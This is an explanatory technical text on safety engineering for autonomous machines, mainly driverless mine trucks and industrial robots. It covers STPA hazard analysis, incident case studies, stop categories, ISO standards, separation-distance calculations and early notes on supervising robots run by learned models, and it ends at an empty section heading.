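Next, the analyst draws everyone and everything that gives commands, placing those with more authority higher up. Downward arrows show commands and upward arrows show feedback. The analyst includes people in the same way as software. The table gives the same information for the crossing.

| Who or what is in control | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Road planner | Open or close a crossing in the control system | Survey maps |
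| Controller | To trucks: destination, speed limit, stop, restart. To light-vehicle drivers: clearance to cross | Positions and truck status on the map, radio calls |
| Truck's control system | Steer, brake, accelerate | Sensor readings, positions of other vehicles |
| Light-vehicle driver | Steer, brake, stop a truck by handset | View of the road, radio calls |

Every controller, human or machine, acts on a picture of the situation, which Leveson and Thomas call a process model, or a mental model if the controller is a person. Feedback keeps the picture accurate. An arrow in the diagram means only that somebody can send a command, not that anyone will receive or obey it.

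The drawing alone can expose faults. In this one, the planner can open a crossing but gets no feedback on whether the signs are up. The light-vehicle driver cannot tell where a truck is about to turn. The controller may be far from both of them. In a statement carried by the trade publication Fully Loaded, Western Australia's regulator noted that operators run the state's autonomous trucks from control rooms on site and in Perth, and said it was critical to verify local conditions.

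### Finding unsafe control actions

An unsafe control action is a command that causes a hazard in a particular context. The analyst considers four ways each command could go wrong. Each row below gives an example that leads to H-1.

| Type | Unsafe control action at the crossing |
|---|---|
| Not given | The controller does not lower the speed limit when rain has made the approach slippery |
| Given when unsafe | The controller clears a light vehicle to cross while a truck standing at the crossing is free to move off by itself |
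| Too early, too late or out of order | The planner opens the crossing in the control system before anyone has marked it on the ground |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The truck's control system releases the brakes when a light vehicle has cleared the crossing but its trailer has not |

The context is essential, because clearing a vehicle to cross is usually harmless. It must also describe the real situation, not what someone believes about it. Writing "The controller clears a vehicle while wrongly thinking the truck is immobilised" would be a mistake at this stage, because the analyst would be settling on one explanation before looking for others.

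Leveson and Thomas keep entries like the second row even though the truck's obstacle sensors might prevent a collision. Analysts using STPA assume the worst case, in which dust has covered the sensors. Even with perfect sensors, nobody would want the controller to give that clearance.

A speed limit was also missing in a real accident in March 2019, when two driverless trucks collided after heavy rain at BHP's Jimblebar iron-ore mine in Western Australia. One was travelling at 14 kilometres an hour and the other at 27. Nobody was hurt. A person was supposed to notice the rain and impose speed restrictions. According to AMSJ's *WA regulator examining autonomous truck incident*, BHP confirmed that it had not applied them because the weather had changed so suddenly.

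### Tracing an action to a false belief

In the fourth step, the analyst works backwards from each unsafe action to find loss scenarios, which explain how it could come about. The controller might be following a bad procedure, passing on someone else's bad instruction, or acting on a false picture of the situation. Some scenarios involve no unsafe command. For example, the truck's control system may brake in good time, but the truck slides across the junction on wet clay.

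The wrongly given clearance is a case of mode confusion, in which a person is wrong about which mode a machine is in. Under the authority table, a truck may not restart itself after a stop. But trucks give way at crossings many times a shift, and the controller cannot approve every departure. Suppose the mine's designers therefore create two modes: *suspended*, in which a truck moves only after a restart order, and *waiting*, in which it moves off as soon as the system shows the road clear.

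Truck 12 stands at the crossing, and a surveyor asks to drive across in front of it. The analyst traces the controller's "yes" backwards:

1. The controller clears the surveyor because he believes that truck 12 is suspended.
2. He believes this because the radio network has been failing all week, and trucks that lose their connection suspend themselves.
3. Truck 12 has not lost its connection. It is waiting because a grader nearby has lost its own, and the system keeps trucks well away from any vehicle it cannot locate.
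4. The map does not correct him, because it shows the same red "stopped" symbol for both modes.
5. When the grader reconnects, the system removes the barrier around it, and truck 12 moves off towards the surveyor.

Almost the same thing happened in Western Australia, according to *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) from DMIRS, then the state's mining regulator. A communications trailer failed, and two driverless trucks stopped. Staff assumed that the trucks had lost their connection and sent two operators to drive them away by hand. But the trucks had stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost theirs. They were in "exception" mode, in which they are unsafe to approach, rather than "suspended".

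As the operators were about to board, someone deactivated the last disconnected vehicle in the system, which removed the "safety bubble" holding the trucks. The trucks sounded their horns twice and resumed their last command. One operator got into a cab and took control, and the other jumped clear as the second truck drove past.

The trucks had lights showing their mode, but the operators did not look at them. DMIRS suggested that earlier communication problems might have reduced the operators' sense of danger. It also found that it was unclear what the trucks would do in each mode, a problem the operators could not have fixed on the spot by paying more attention.

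Leveson and Thomas describe a case in which a command also outlasted the situation it was meant for. People in an aircraft's cockpit ordered the bomb-bay door to close while a mechanical interlock was holding it open for maintenance. The command stayed in the system, and when a maintenance worker released the interlock several hours later, the door closed and killed him.

People can also mistake other kinds of machine mode. For a mine truck, these include what it is doing (loading or hauling), who is commanding it (the controller or a driver in the cab), and what the map is set to display. Leveson and Thomas recommend involving a human-factors specialist in this part of the analysis, since people can misread a situation in many more ways than a sensor can.

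### Writing requirements that someone can test

Each unsafe action and scenario leads to a requirement that would prevent it. The requirements below are specific enough to test. "The controller must be aware of the truck's mode" would be too vague, because nobody could say whether the mine had met it. The figures are illustrative, and a real mine would set its own.

| Problem | Requirement | Test |
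|---|---|---|
| Mode confusion | The map shows "waiting" and "suspended" in different words and colours within two seconds of a change | Switch a truck between modes 50 times; controllers who cannot see the truck name the mode correctly every time |
| Wrong clearance | The system refuses a clearance until every truck that could reach the crossing confirms that it is suspended | Request clearance with a truck in each of the other modes; the system refuses every time |
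| Old command | A truck that has waited for 60 seconds suspends itself and deletes its last movement order | Hold a truck for 61 seconds, then clear the road; the truck stays put |
| Unmarked crossing | The system keeps a crossing closed until a person on site confirms its signs | Try to open a crossing without confirmation; it stays closed |
| Missing speed limit | All trucks in the area slow to the wet-road limit within five seconds of any truck's wheels slipping | Simulate a wheel slip and time the response |
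| Sliding through | A loaded truck stops at least 10 metres short of an occupied crossing on the wettest road the mine allows | Send a truck towards a dummy vehicle on a soaked road |
| Early release | The brakes stay on until the whole crossing has been clear for three seconds | Tow a low trailer across in front of a truck |

Several of these requirements take a task away from the controller. Under the clearance rule, he can still be wrong about truck 12, but his mistake no longer puts the surveyor in front of a moving truck. The wet-road limit needs particular care, since one of the Jimblebar trucks was travelling at only 14 kilometres an hour.

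A published catalogue can help engineers find gaps in such a list. In *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026) sorted 361 requirements from 14 standards, technical reports and papers into six broad categories. They then tested the scheme on 448 further requirements, and 412 fitted. One category covers monitoring how well the people and machines are performing. The mine's list has no requirement of this kind, such as a check on whether the controller is too tired to work. However, a catalogue can only reveal gaps that other engineers have already filled, so it cannot show that a list is complete.

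### Checking the crossing against incidents and official guidance

The accident reports contain things that the analysis missed. Checking for such omissions is a harder test than checking whether the analysis found the right unsafe actions, because those are easy to find after reading the reports.

In the 2021 near miss, the trucks moved because someone deactivated a vehicle in the control system. The mine's control structure does not include that command, so the analysis could not have identified it as unsafe. The analysis needs a new entry for the controller removing a vehicle from the system while the vehicle or its crew is still on the road. DMIRS also criticised staff's ability to override functions designed as critical safety controls.

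In the water-cart collision, the driver had a display for following the truck's path but was still not fully aware of where it was going. The mine's requirements improve the controller's map but give light-vehicle drivers no indication of where a truck is about to go. The clearance rule also works only if drivers ask for clearance. In WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 214*, supervisors in a light vehicle saw an empty haul truck leave a single-lane controlled area and assumed it was safe to go in. They entered without following the entry procedure, and a loaded truck hit them on their way out. The report does not describe the truck as autonomous, but the same problem would arise with a driverless one.

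The state's guidance on such machines is the Department of Mines and Petroleum's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015). Its list of risks supports much of the crossing analysis. The list includes intersections that exist only in software, accidental switching between modes, and remote restarts by someone who cannot tell what is happening around the truck. It also includes risks that the analysis left out, such as hacked communications and the loss of experienced staff. The code suggests several methods for finding hazards, including a hazard and operability study, in which a team considers how a process could deviate from its intended behaviour. It does not mention STPA, so using that method is a mine's own choice.

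As Mining Technology pointed out in *Two autonomous trucks collide in heavy rain at BHP's Jimblebar hub*, the code offers little guidance on rain beyond ceasing operations in adverse weather. It lists sliding and skidding among the risks but sets no limits for wet roads, so each mine has to work out its own.

*Road and traffic management at Western Australian mines* (2026), a newer code from the Department of Local Government, Industry Regulation and Safety, covers all mine traffic, with or without drivers. Under the state's regulations, roads where mobile machinery operates are a "principal mining hazard", meaning they have a reasonable potential to kill several people, and the mine must have a plan for managing that hazard. Courts may use the code as evidence of what a mine should have known. The code also warns that traffic documents do not reduce risk on their own.

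Mines must first try to eliminate a risk, and only then control what remains. For the crossing, this means considering a separate road or a bridge for light vehicles before writing any rules about clearances. The 2015 code also suggests separate roads. An analyst focused on modes and radio messages could easily overlook the option of having no crossing.

### How STPA compares with other methods

Leveson and Thomas write that STPA has been compared many times with fault trees, hazard and operability studies and other established methods, and that every time it found all the scenarios the others found and many more, at much lower cost. But they are the method's leading advocates, and their handbook gives no study designs or figures for these comparisons. Finding more scenarios also does not prove that the finished machine will have fewer accidents.

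The complaint that STPA is laborious has some basis. The small control structure for the crossing contains 13 commands, and the analyst must consider four types of unsafe action for each, which makes 52 combinations. Many of these have several contexts, and each unsafe action can have a dozen causes. Leveson and Thomas advise starting with a coarse drawing and adding detail only where it is needed. They also argue that early analysis saves money, because a requirement is cheaper to change than a finished machine. Their argument is plausible for a new mine but less helpful for one whose trucks are already running.

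The results also depend on the analyst. Leveson and Thomas call the four types of unsafe action provably complete, meaning that every unsafe action will fit one of them, but an analyst can still fail to think of the grader with the broken radio or leave out the command that removes a vehicle from the system. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, acknowledges that analysts need training and practice with a qualified instructor to become proficient. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, presents a more formal way to build scenarios, partly to help newcomers who get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps. For the mine, a cheaper safeguard would be to have a surveyor and a mechanic read the drawing, since they know which commands people really use.

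STPA gives no probabilities, and its advocates regard this as a strength. Engineers can estimate from records how often worn brakes fail, but software makes the same error every time the same conditions arise, and people's decisions are not random in the way wear is. Leveson and Thomas report that project teams have dismissed hazards as extremely unlikely when there were plausible ways for them to happen.

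But a mine with a limited budget has to decide what to fix first. The handbook suggests ranking results by the seriousness of the loss. That does not help at the crossing, because all four unsafe actions there could kill someone. A 2023 guide to STPA by VTT, a Finnish research centre, includes a section on prioritising results as an extension to the basic method.

The mine can sensibly use both approaches. STPA is better for finding the wrong clearance and the unmarked crossing, while FMEA and fault trees suit the brakes and sensors, which have failure records. Any estimate of how often a controller will mistake a waiting truck for a suspended one would be largely guesswork. The mine does not need that estimate to justify a system that refuses the clearance, because the change is cheap and the mistake has already nearly killed two people.

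## Building limits and stops that work

A system that rejects a wrong clearance protects the surveyor even if the controller never notices his mistake. Engineers prefer this kind of protection because nobody has to see the danger and react in time. They start with limits built into the machine and its surroundings, and use stop buttons for the dangers that remain.

### Low speed and low force

The most direct limit is to make a machine too slow or too weak to do serious harm. A machine's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, so halving the speed removes three-quarters of the energy. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share space with people, also limits the force a robot may apply to each part of the body. A robot may press steadily on someone's chest with at most 140 newtons, roughly the weight of a 14-kilogram object.

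A heavy robot can work near people if it stops when it touches them. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) describes tests of a touch-sensitive cover that makes a robot stop. One of the robots weighed about 255 kilograms and, without the cover, would not have stopped before hurting the person it hit.

The usual speed limit for a robot with someone working beside it is 25 centimetres a second. Helander and Karwan (1987), in *Human Motor Reactions to Dangerous Motions in Robot Operations*, called this figure "clearly arbitrary" and wrote that members of the committees that set it recognised this. A lower Japanese figure, 14 centimetres a second, came from an experiment. Eleven people pressed a button to raise a robot arm, which moved towards them instead. They took 0.53 seconds on average to let go, and the experimenters allowed 1.42 seconds to cover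 slower reactions. At 14 centimetres a second, the arm would travel about 20 centimetres in that time and stop just short of the person's face at the closest distance the experimenters expected. At 25 centimetres a second, it would travel 36 centimetres and hit the person.

People also come closer to slow machines. In another Japanese experiment that Helander and Karwan describe, students stood as near to an approaching arm as they thought safe. The median distance was 19.5 centimetres when the arm moved at 46 centimetres a second, but only 1.3 centimetres when it moved at 14. Those distances gave the students about 0.4 seconds to react at the higher speed and less than 0.1 at the lower, both shorter than the average reaction time in the button experiment. Helander and Karwan doubted that students in a laboratory behave like robot operators, so the exact distances may not apply in a factory.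 The result is still a good reason not to make low speed the only protection.

A mine truck is dangerous at any useful speed. A 400-tonne truck moving at 25 centimetres a second has as much energy as a small car at 16 kilometres an hour. The mine therefore has to keep people and moving trucks apart.

### Fences, interlocks and lockout

A fence keeps people out of a machine's reach, and an interlock on its gate cuts the power if someone opens it. The fence also has to be hard to cross anywhere else. In 1984 a die-cast operator in Michigan climbed over or went through a safety rail around a working robot, apparently to clear scrap metal from the floor, bypassing the interlocked entrance. The back of the robot pinned him against a steel post. According to CDC, the US public health agency, the robot stalled but kept pressing on his chest, and he died.

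NIOSH's *Fatal Accident Summary Report*, from the US institute for workplace safety research, suggested that the victim's behaviour may have been the major factor, but its recommendations also point to design problems. It called for fences with interlocked gates instead of rails, and warned that posts installed to restrain a runaway arm can create gaps in which the arm traps a person. A better design for either the rail or the post might have saved him.

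An interlock, such as a gate that cuts a robot's power when it opens, suits short, frequent visits because it takes only seconds to use. Helander and Karwan studied a factory where operators of welding robots cleaned a welding tip, close to the arm, about 30 times a day. The factory had no safety gates or lockout procedure, and the painted outline of the robots' reach had faded from the floor. If a full lockout took five minutes, 30 of them would take two and a half hours a day, and the operators would soon stop doing it.

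Repairs need lockout because a colleague may restart the machine without knowing that someone is inside. Workers shut the machine down, disconnect every energy source and each fit a personal lock to the switch. They release any stored energy, then try to start the machine to check that it stays off. Each person keeps their key until they are out.

*A consideration of the operation of automatic production machines* (Hoshi and Sugimoto, 2015) describes two ways in which lockout fails. If someone loses a key, the machine stays off longer than necessary. If someone goes in without fitting a lock, or a colleague uses a spare key, the machine may start with a person inside. Hoshi and Sugimoto suggest that lockout is not widely used in Japan because a single late worker can hold up the whole line. Of 23 deaths involving industrial robots in Japan between 2000 and 2009, 18 happened while people were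 fixing faults on live machines and only two happened in normal operation. The figures do not give the hours spent on each task, but fault-fixing surely takes up far less than a tenth of a robot's working life.

Switching off a machine's electricity may leave other energy stored in it. In *Safety problems with Industrial Robots and FTA*, a study from the Japanese labour ministry's safety institute, Kawaguchi, Sugimoto and colleagues (1982) advise workers to release the air pressure before freeing a jammed pneumatic arm. They also cite a car factory's report that an arm shot upwards when someone shut off the hydraulic supply. At the mine, a mechanic has to lock the truck's battery switch and also chock its wheels, prop its raised tray and bleed the pressure from its hydraulics.

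### Kenji Urada and the fence that was also a switch

Kenji Urada's death in 1981 shows that an interlock can be bypassed and that colleagues need to know how to stop the machine. According to *Robot hazards* (2018), the wire-mesh fence he apparently jumped over was also the off switch, but it did not look like one and his colleagues did not know about it.

Accounts differ on why the arm moved. Hackaday says Urada activated it by accident in manual mode. Fujimori (藤森), in *産業用ロボットの特別規制について*, a Japanese government-funded review of robot regulation, says Urada was servicing a machine next to the robot, and groups his death with others in which a robot suddenly resumed normal work while someone dealt with a fault. Kawaguchi and colleagues describe a very similar accident without naming the victim. A worker disconnected a gear-finishing machine from its robot, adjusted it by hand and reconnected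 it. The arm, which had been waiting behind him, then extended and crushed him. If that worker was Urada, the arm moved as programmed.

The factory later put man-high fences around its two remaining robots, which suggests that the original fence was too low. In 1983 the Japanese government added robots to its safety regulations and required employers to fence them off or otherwise prevent contact. Fujimori lists light sensors, a person on watch, and a rope with a warning sign among the accepted alternatives. An employer who uses a rope must also instruct the workers, but a rope would have been even easier for Urada to cross than the original fence.

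The UN's labour agency drew a different lesson from the case. *Robots May Imperil Safety, Group Warns*, a 1985 Reuters report in the Los Angeles Times, relays the agency's view that most robot accidents result from human error and that greater awareness could prevent them. Hoshi and Sugimoto assume that everyone makes mistakes, so the machine must stay safe when they do. Awareness would have helped Urada's colleagues, who needed to know only one fact about the fence. It is less dependable for the person doing the repair, who may know the rule and still take the short way in to fix a small fault.

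### Stop categories

Stops differ in what they do to the power. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories.

| Category | What happens | Power afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power to the motors goes off at once, and brakes or friction bring the machine to rest | Off |
| 1 | The motors bring the machine to rest under control, then the power goes off | Off |
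| 2 | The motors bring the machine to rest under control | On |

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. A category 2 stop leaves the motors powered, so a fault or a stray command can set the machine moving again.

Category 0 gives up control of the motion, so a fast-moving arm may coast further on its brakes alone than it would if its motors slowed it. Kawaguchi and colleagues also warn that a sudden stop can make a robot throw the object it is holding. Category 1 avoids much of this, but only if the motor control works, so designers add a timer that cuts the power after a fixed delay whether or not the machine has slowed down.

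Early robots did not follow any such scheme consistently. Kawaguchi and colleagues found that the effect of an emergency stop varied by manufacturer, and that some robots braked with their motors and kept the power on. A worker who had learned on one make that the emergency stop cut the power could have been in danger if they assumed the same of another.

Hoshi and Sugimoto treat the emergency stop as the last of four defences, after normal control, automatic correction and automatic stopping. An accident happens only if all four fail, and by the time someone presses the button, the other three usually have. Pressing it by mistake loses some production, but pressing it too late can kill someone, so the button is large, red on a yellow background and easy to hit. The start button is recessed or covered for the same reason, but this design helps only if people are willing to press the emergency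 stop.

### Enabling devices

A person who teaches a robot its movements often has to stand beside it with the power on, so neither a fence nor a lockout can protect them. Instead, they use a three-position enabling device, a spring-loaded switch on the handheld control. The robot can move only while the person holds the switch in its middle position. Releasing the switch or squeezing it hard stops the robot, because a frightened person may do either.

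The enabling switch permits movement but does not start it, so the person must also press a button for the direction, and they can press the wrong one. At the factory that Helander and Karwan studied, operators were confused because two models of robot had handheld controls with very different layouts. After a wrong press, the robot keeps moving until the person lets go of the enabling switch, so the speed limit is needed as well. The switch protects only the person holding it, so a colleague inside the fence needs their own.

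### A motionless robot may only be waiting

Kawaguchi and colleagues list seven reasons why a robot may be standing still. An emergency stop, a pause command or a fault may have halted it, or a runaway movement may have ended in a stop. It may also have finished its program, be waiting for a signal, or be holding a position as part of its task. They single out the last two as unsafe because the robot is still in automatic operation and something other than a person will start it again.

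In one case, a worker saw that a loading robot had stopped and climbed onto the conveyor to remove a faulty part. While doing so, he probably tripped a switch that signaled the arrival of a part and restarted the robot. Its arm pressed him against the conveyor.

The length of a pause is a poor guide to whether a robot is safe to approach. In another experiment that Helander and Karwan describe, students judged whether they could safely pick up a part from under a robot arm during pauses of up to four seconds. They considered three- and four-second pauses completely safe at every arm speed, but the experimenter thought such pauses would be unsafe in a real factory.

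Indicator lights could show whether a machine is running or stopped if everyone used the same colours. Hoshi and Sugimoto cite a 2011 survey in Japan in which 60% of respondents reported a green light for a running machine, while 14% reported green for a stopped one. A worker who changed factories could have mistaken a running machine for a stopped one. The respondents were attending lectures on machine-safety standards, so practice elsewhere may well have been worse.

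The safe rule is to treat a motionless robot as a moving one until somebody has cut its power and made sure the power cannot come back on. NIOSH's 1984 alert was less strict, since it let people enter once a robot was on "hold". According to Kawaguchi and colleagues, a robot on hold still has live motors and can start unexpectedly if a component fails. The mine's "waiting" mode has the same weakness, so a mechanic who approaches truck 12 needs it locked out regardless of the status shown on the map.

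### What ISO 10218 requires

The main international safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. The current edition, from 2025, replaced the 2011 edition. Part 1 is for robot manufacturers, and part 2 is for the companies that build the robots into a working installation.

The basic stopping rules carry over from the older edition. Every robot needs an emergency stop and a separate protective stop, which a gate switch or a sensor can trigger. The emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. A protective stop may also be category 2, but only if a safety-rated monitor cuts the power if the stationary robot moves. In ordinary manual operation, the person inside the fence must hold an enabling device, and the robot's speed must not exceed 25 centimetres a second, an arbitrary figure that dates from the 1980s.

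The 2025 edition also specifies how reliable each safety function must be, whereas the older edition mostly used a general default. It puts small, slow and weak robots in a separate class with less demanding requirements for their safety systems. It requires protection against cyberattacks that could affect safety.

Part 2 now includes the rules for people and robots that share a workspace, which used to be in a separate document, ISO/TS 15066. Guertler, Amin and colleagues set out the earlier rules in *Principles to support safe design of collaborative robotic systems* (2022). An operator must be able to stop the robot with a single action or have a clear way out. After the system detects a fault in its safety parts, the robot must stay still until someone deliberately restarts it from outside the shared space. The earlier rules let a robot share space with people in four ways: stopping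 when a person enters, moving only when a person guides it by hand, keeping its distance, or limiting its force. The new edition treats the first as an ordinary stopping function and keeps the other three.

It also uses the term "collaborative applications" instead of "collaborative robots". The change has a practical purpose, because even a gentle arm becomes dangerous once someone fits it with a knife. Guertler and colleagues report that people in industry often confuse collaborative robots with ordinary industrial ones, and that some companies have put industrial robots to collaborative use without suitable protection.

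Driverless mine trucks fall outside ISO 10218. ISO 17757 covers autonomous earth-moving and mining machines, but safe distances are calculated the same way for both.

### Calculating the separation distance

A robot that protects people by keeping its distance must begin to stop while they are still far enough away. Let *u* be the person's walking speed, *v* the robot's speed, *r* the time the system takes to react and *s* the time the robot takes to stop. The minimum distance is then

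*S* = *u*(*r* + *s*) + *vr* + ½*vs* + *C* + *Z*

Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres a second while the robot approaches at 1.0. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the robot then brakes steadily for 0.3 seconds.

| Term | What it covers | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *u*(*r* + *s*) | The person keeps walking until the robot has stopped | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
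| *vr* | The robot keeps moving at full speed before it brakes | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| ½*vs* | The robot slows to a halt | ½ × 1.0 × 0.3 | 0.15 m |
| Total | | | 0.89 m |

The half appears because a robot that brakes steadily from 1.0 metre a second averages half that speed.

The last two terms are allowances. *C* covers how far a person can reach past the sensor before it detects them, and *Z* covers errors in measuring where the person and the robot are. Adding a typical 0.85 metres for an outstretched arm and 0.10 metres for measurement errors more than doubles the distance, from 0.89 to 1.84 metres.

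The result is only as accurate as the figures used to calculate it. A person who runs will cover more ground than the formula assumes, and a robot with a heavy load or worn brakes will take longer to stop. The engineer should measure the stopping time with the heaviest load at the highest permitted speed, and measure it again as the robot ages.

The same formula gives much larger distances at the mine. Suppose a truck and a light vehicle approach each other at 40 kilometres an hour, the truck needs one second to react, and its brakes slow it by 2 metres per second every second. The truck travels 11 metres before braking and 31 metres while braking. In that time, the light vehicle covers 73 metres if its driver does nothing. The truck must therefore start to react when the two are 115 metres apart, before any allowances. If the truck approaches at 20 kilometres an hour instead, the distance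 falls to 55 metres. A mine whose sensors can reliably detect a light vehicle only 80 metres ahead has to slow its trucks, because a stop button cannot reduce the distance they need enough to prevent a collision.

### Keeping the stop separate from what it stops

A stop button that sends a message to a machine's main computer won't work if that computer freezes. If a self-driving truck's navigation software crashed with the throttle open, for example, the message would go unread. The stop has to reach the power or the brakes without going through the main computer.

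The Zwicky Transient Facility, an astronomical survey in California, uses a robot arm to change the filters on its telescope camera. *The Zwicky Transient Facility* (2020) describes how panic buttons around the dome, switches on the doors and the arm's own controller all feed into a separate safety controller made by another company. The arm can run only while the safety controller holds certain inputs closed, so a cut wire or a loss of power stops the arm, just as pressing a button does. The final signal still goes to the arm's own control cabinet, so the arrangement also relies on the cabinet's safety inputs working independently of its motion software.

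The mine can do the same with a truck's brakes. Springs press the brakes on, and hydraulic pressure holds them off while a safety relay has power. The stop button cuts power to the relay, so the brakes engage whatever the navigation computer is doing. A similar separation lets a simple, checked system override a controller whose behaviour engineers cannot fully predict.

Engineers often add a second stopping channel in case the first fails. Suppose each channel fails once in every 100 demands, and either one alone can stop the truck. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 demands:

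0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

But two channels may share a power supply, a cable route or a software error. Suppose 5% of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both. The shared failures then occur in 0.05 × 0.01 of demands, and the remaining 95% still have to coincide by chance:

0.05 × 0.01 + (0.95 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.0006

That is about six failures in 10,000 demands, nearly six times as many as the first calculation gave. Shared causes account for five of the six. A third identical channel would remove almost all of the chance coincidences but none of those five. Halving the shared causes, for instance by giving each channel its own power supply, would cut the total to about three and a half.

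The 5% is an engineering estimate in most projects, because shared failures are too rare for one company to count. The mine can still use the calculation to decide where to spend its money. Two radio receivers of the same model on the same mast offer little more protection against lightning than one. A radio stop and a backup obstacle sensor on the truck share fewer weaknesses, although a dust storm could conceivably affect both.

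### Choosing a safe state when stopping is dangerous

So far, stopping has meant standing still without power. For some machines that would cause an accident, so the designer has to find a different safe state and work out what the machine needs to reach it.

An aircraft cannot safely stop in midair, since even a hovering drone will run out of energy. Its safe state is on the ground, away from people. The stop function therefore has to keep the engines, the flight controls and some means of navigation working until the aircraft lands. Cutting a drone's motors in an emergency can be reasonable over an empty field, but over a crowd it would drop the drone on people.

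In a process plant, the safe position differs from valve to valve. Designers usually choose a fuel valve that springs shut when the power fails, and a cooling-water valve that springs open. Some plants also remain dangerous long after the main process has stopped, and need power to keep them safe. When an earthquake struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan in March 2011, the three running reactors shut down automatically, as designed. But nuclear fuel continues to produce heat after shutdown, and the tsunami that followed knocked out the power for cooling, so all three reactors melted down.

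A humanoid robot uses its motors to balance. If an emergency stop cuts their power at once, the robot falls and can land on someone standing closer than its own height. A category 1 stop gives it time to kneel or sit before the power goes off. This requires working balance control, and someone may have pressed the button because the balance control failed. The separation distance should therefore allow for the fall. For a robot 1.7 metres tall, the 0.89 metres in the earlier example would become about 2.6 metres, which removes much of the benefit of a machine meant to work in spaces built for people.

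The established robot standards assume a machine that stays upright without power. An ISO working group is writing ISO 25785-1 for industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively, on legs or wheels. It was a working draft in 2025, and ISO standards commonly take about three years to develop. A draft can change, so a manufacturer cannot yet use it to prove that a particular way of stopping is acceptable. Until a final text exists, a company that buys a humanoid should ask to see what happens when someone presses the emergency stop while the robot is mid-step and carrying a full load, and it needs to put a fence around the robot if it falls over.

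### The Cruise car that moved again

Driverless cars can usually stop safely, but they may stop in dangerous places, so designers program many of them to pull over after a minor collision. On 2 October 2023, a driverless car in San Francisco dragged an injured woman along the road while pulling over.

A car with a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but ran into her and stopped with her underneath. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. The car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres, at up to 12 kilometres an hour, before stopping again. According to the engineering firm Exponent, which investigated for Cruise, the car made this final stop because it detected a fault in the movement of its wheels. It had not recognised that a person was beneath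 it.

California suspended Cruise's permits later that month, partly because officials said the company had not shown them the dragging. Cruise recalled 950 cars to make them stay where they were after similar crashes.

Pulling over is sensible after a scrape on a busy road, where a stationary car could cause another collision. The software's error was to move the car without knowing whether that was safe, when staying put was tolerable for everyone. Suppose dragging a person is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane. The car should then move only if the chance that somebody is underneath is below about one in 1,000. When the software cannot properly identify what the car has just hit, it has far too little information to put the chance that low.

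The mine can make this a rule. After a truck touches anything, or anyone presses a stop, the truck holds its brakes where it is, without first moving out of the way, until a person has looked underneath and around it.

### Losing the radio link

A remote stop depends on a radio link, so designers have to decide what the machine does when it receives no signal. If the handset transmits only when someone presses the stop button, a truck behind a hill will miss the signal and keep driving, because it cannot distinguish a broken link from a button that nobody has pressed.

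The transmitter usually sends a regular signal, often called a heartbeat, for as long as the truck is allowed to move. The truck stops if it stops receiving the signal, so a flat battery, a damaged aerial or a collapsed mast will stop it without anyone pressing a button.

It is difficult to choose how long the truck should wait before stopping. Suppose the transmitter sends ten signals a second and 5% of them are lost at random. If the truck stops after two missed signals in a row, it will stop unnecessarily about 86 times an hour. If it waits for five, it will do so about once every four days. Waiting for five signals takes half a second, and in that time a truck and a light vehicle approaching each other, each at 40 kilometres an hour, get about 11 metres closer. The mine should add that distance to the 115 metres at which the truck has to react.

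Real radio losses come in bursts because they share a cause, such as a truck passing behind a stockpile, so the true number of false stops would be higher than calculated by assuming independent losses. The mine could lengthen the wait, but a better radio mast would reduce false stops without adding to the stopping distance. False stops can also affect how staff interpret later stops. In the 2021 near miss in Western Australia, staff who were used to communication failures misread why two trucks had stopped.

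Unmanned aircraft need a plan for losing contact with their operators, because they cannot simply stop. They typically follow a stored route home or circle while they try to reconnect. In August 2010 the US Navy lost contact with a Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, during a test flight in Maryland. The helicopter had a stored plan for this, but a software fault kept it from following the plan. It flew about 37 kilometres and entered restricted airspace near Washington before operators regained control.

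The mine's trucks have an easier task, though an immediate stop can still leave one across a junction. If a truck loses the network at a junction, the mine could let it continue to the far side at walking pace, provided its own sensors show a clear path. But the truck stays where it is if it has also touched something or lost the heartbeat of a handset that someone nearby is carrying. The controller then keeps other traffic away until somebody reaches the truck.

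## Supervising robots run by learned models

So far the mine's trucks have followed rules that engineers wrote, such as holding the brakes after touching anything. A growing number of robots instead choose their movements with a neural network, a program with millions or billions of numbers that a computer adjusts by training on examples. If the examples are recordings of people operating a robot by hand, the network learns to imitate those people. Nobody writes down what the robot should do in each situation, so its behaviour is harder to check in advance.

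### What changes when a robot learns its behaviour

An engineer can read a truck's written rule for wet roads and work out what the truck will do, but a trained network contains no such rule. In the hazard analysis of the mine's crossing, the analyst would still find the same unsafe actions for a truck run by a learned model, such as braking too late, but could not list all the conditions that cause them.

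Testing fills only part of the gap. If a truck passes the crossing 1,000 times without a mistake, and the tests resemble real traffic, the mine can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. A fleet that makes 1,000 crossings a day could still fail three times a day.

A network also produces a movement for every image it receives, including images unlike any in its training. Suppose the mine trained its trucks in the dry season, and a flooded ramp now reflects the sky. The network still outputs a steering angle, with no indication that the scene is new. The truck may keep driving smoothly into danger, whereas a truck with written rules can stop when no rule fits, and the controller will notice the stop. Engineers can add software that estimates how unfamiliar a scene is. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that such estimates expose some of a model's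 limits, but their value depends on whether the rest of the machine acts on them.

The third difference is that an update can change behavior it was not meant to change. Retraining a truck's network to handle flooded ramps can alter how the truck takes a dry corner, because it changes numbers that the network also uses for everything else. If the mine installs the new version overnight, every truck changes at once, whereas a worn brake affects only one. The 1,000 clean crossings are then weak evidence about the new version, because the old network made them. The controller's expectations of how the trucks behave may also be out of date by morning.

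### Vision-language-action models

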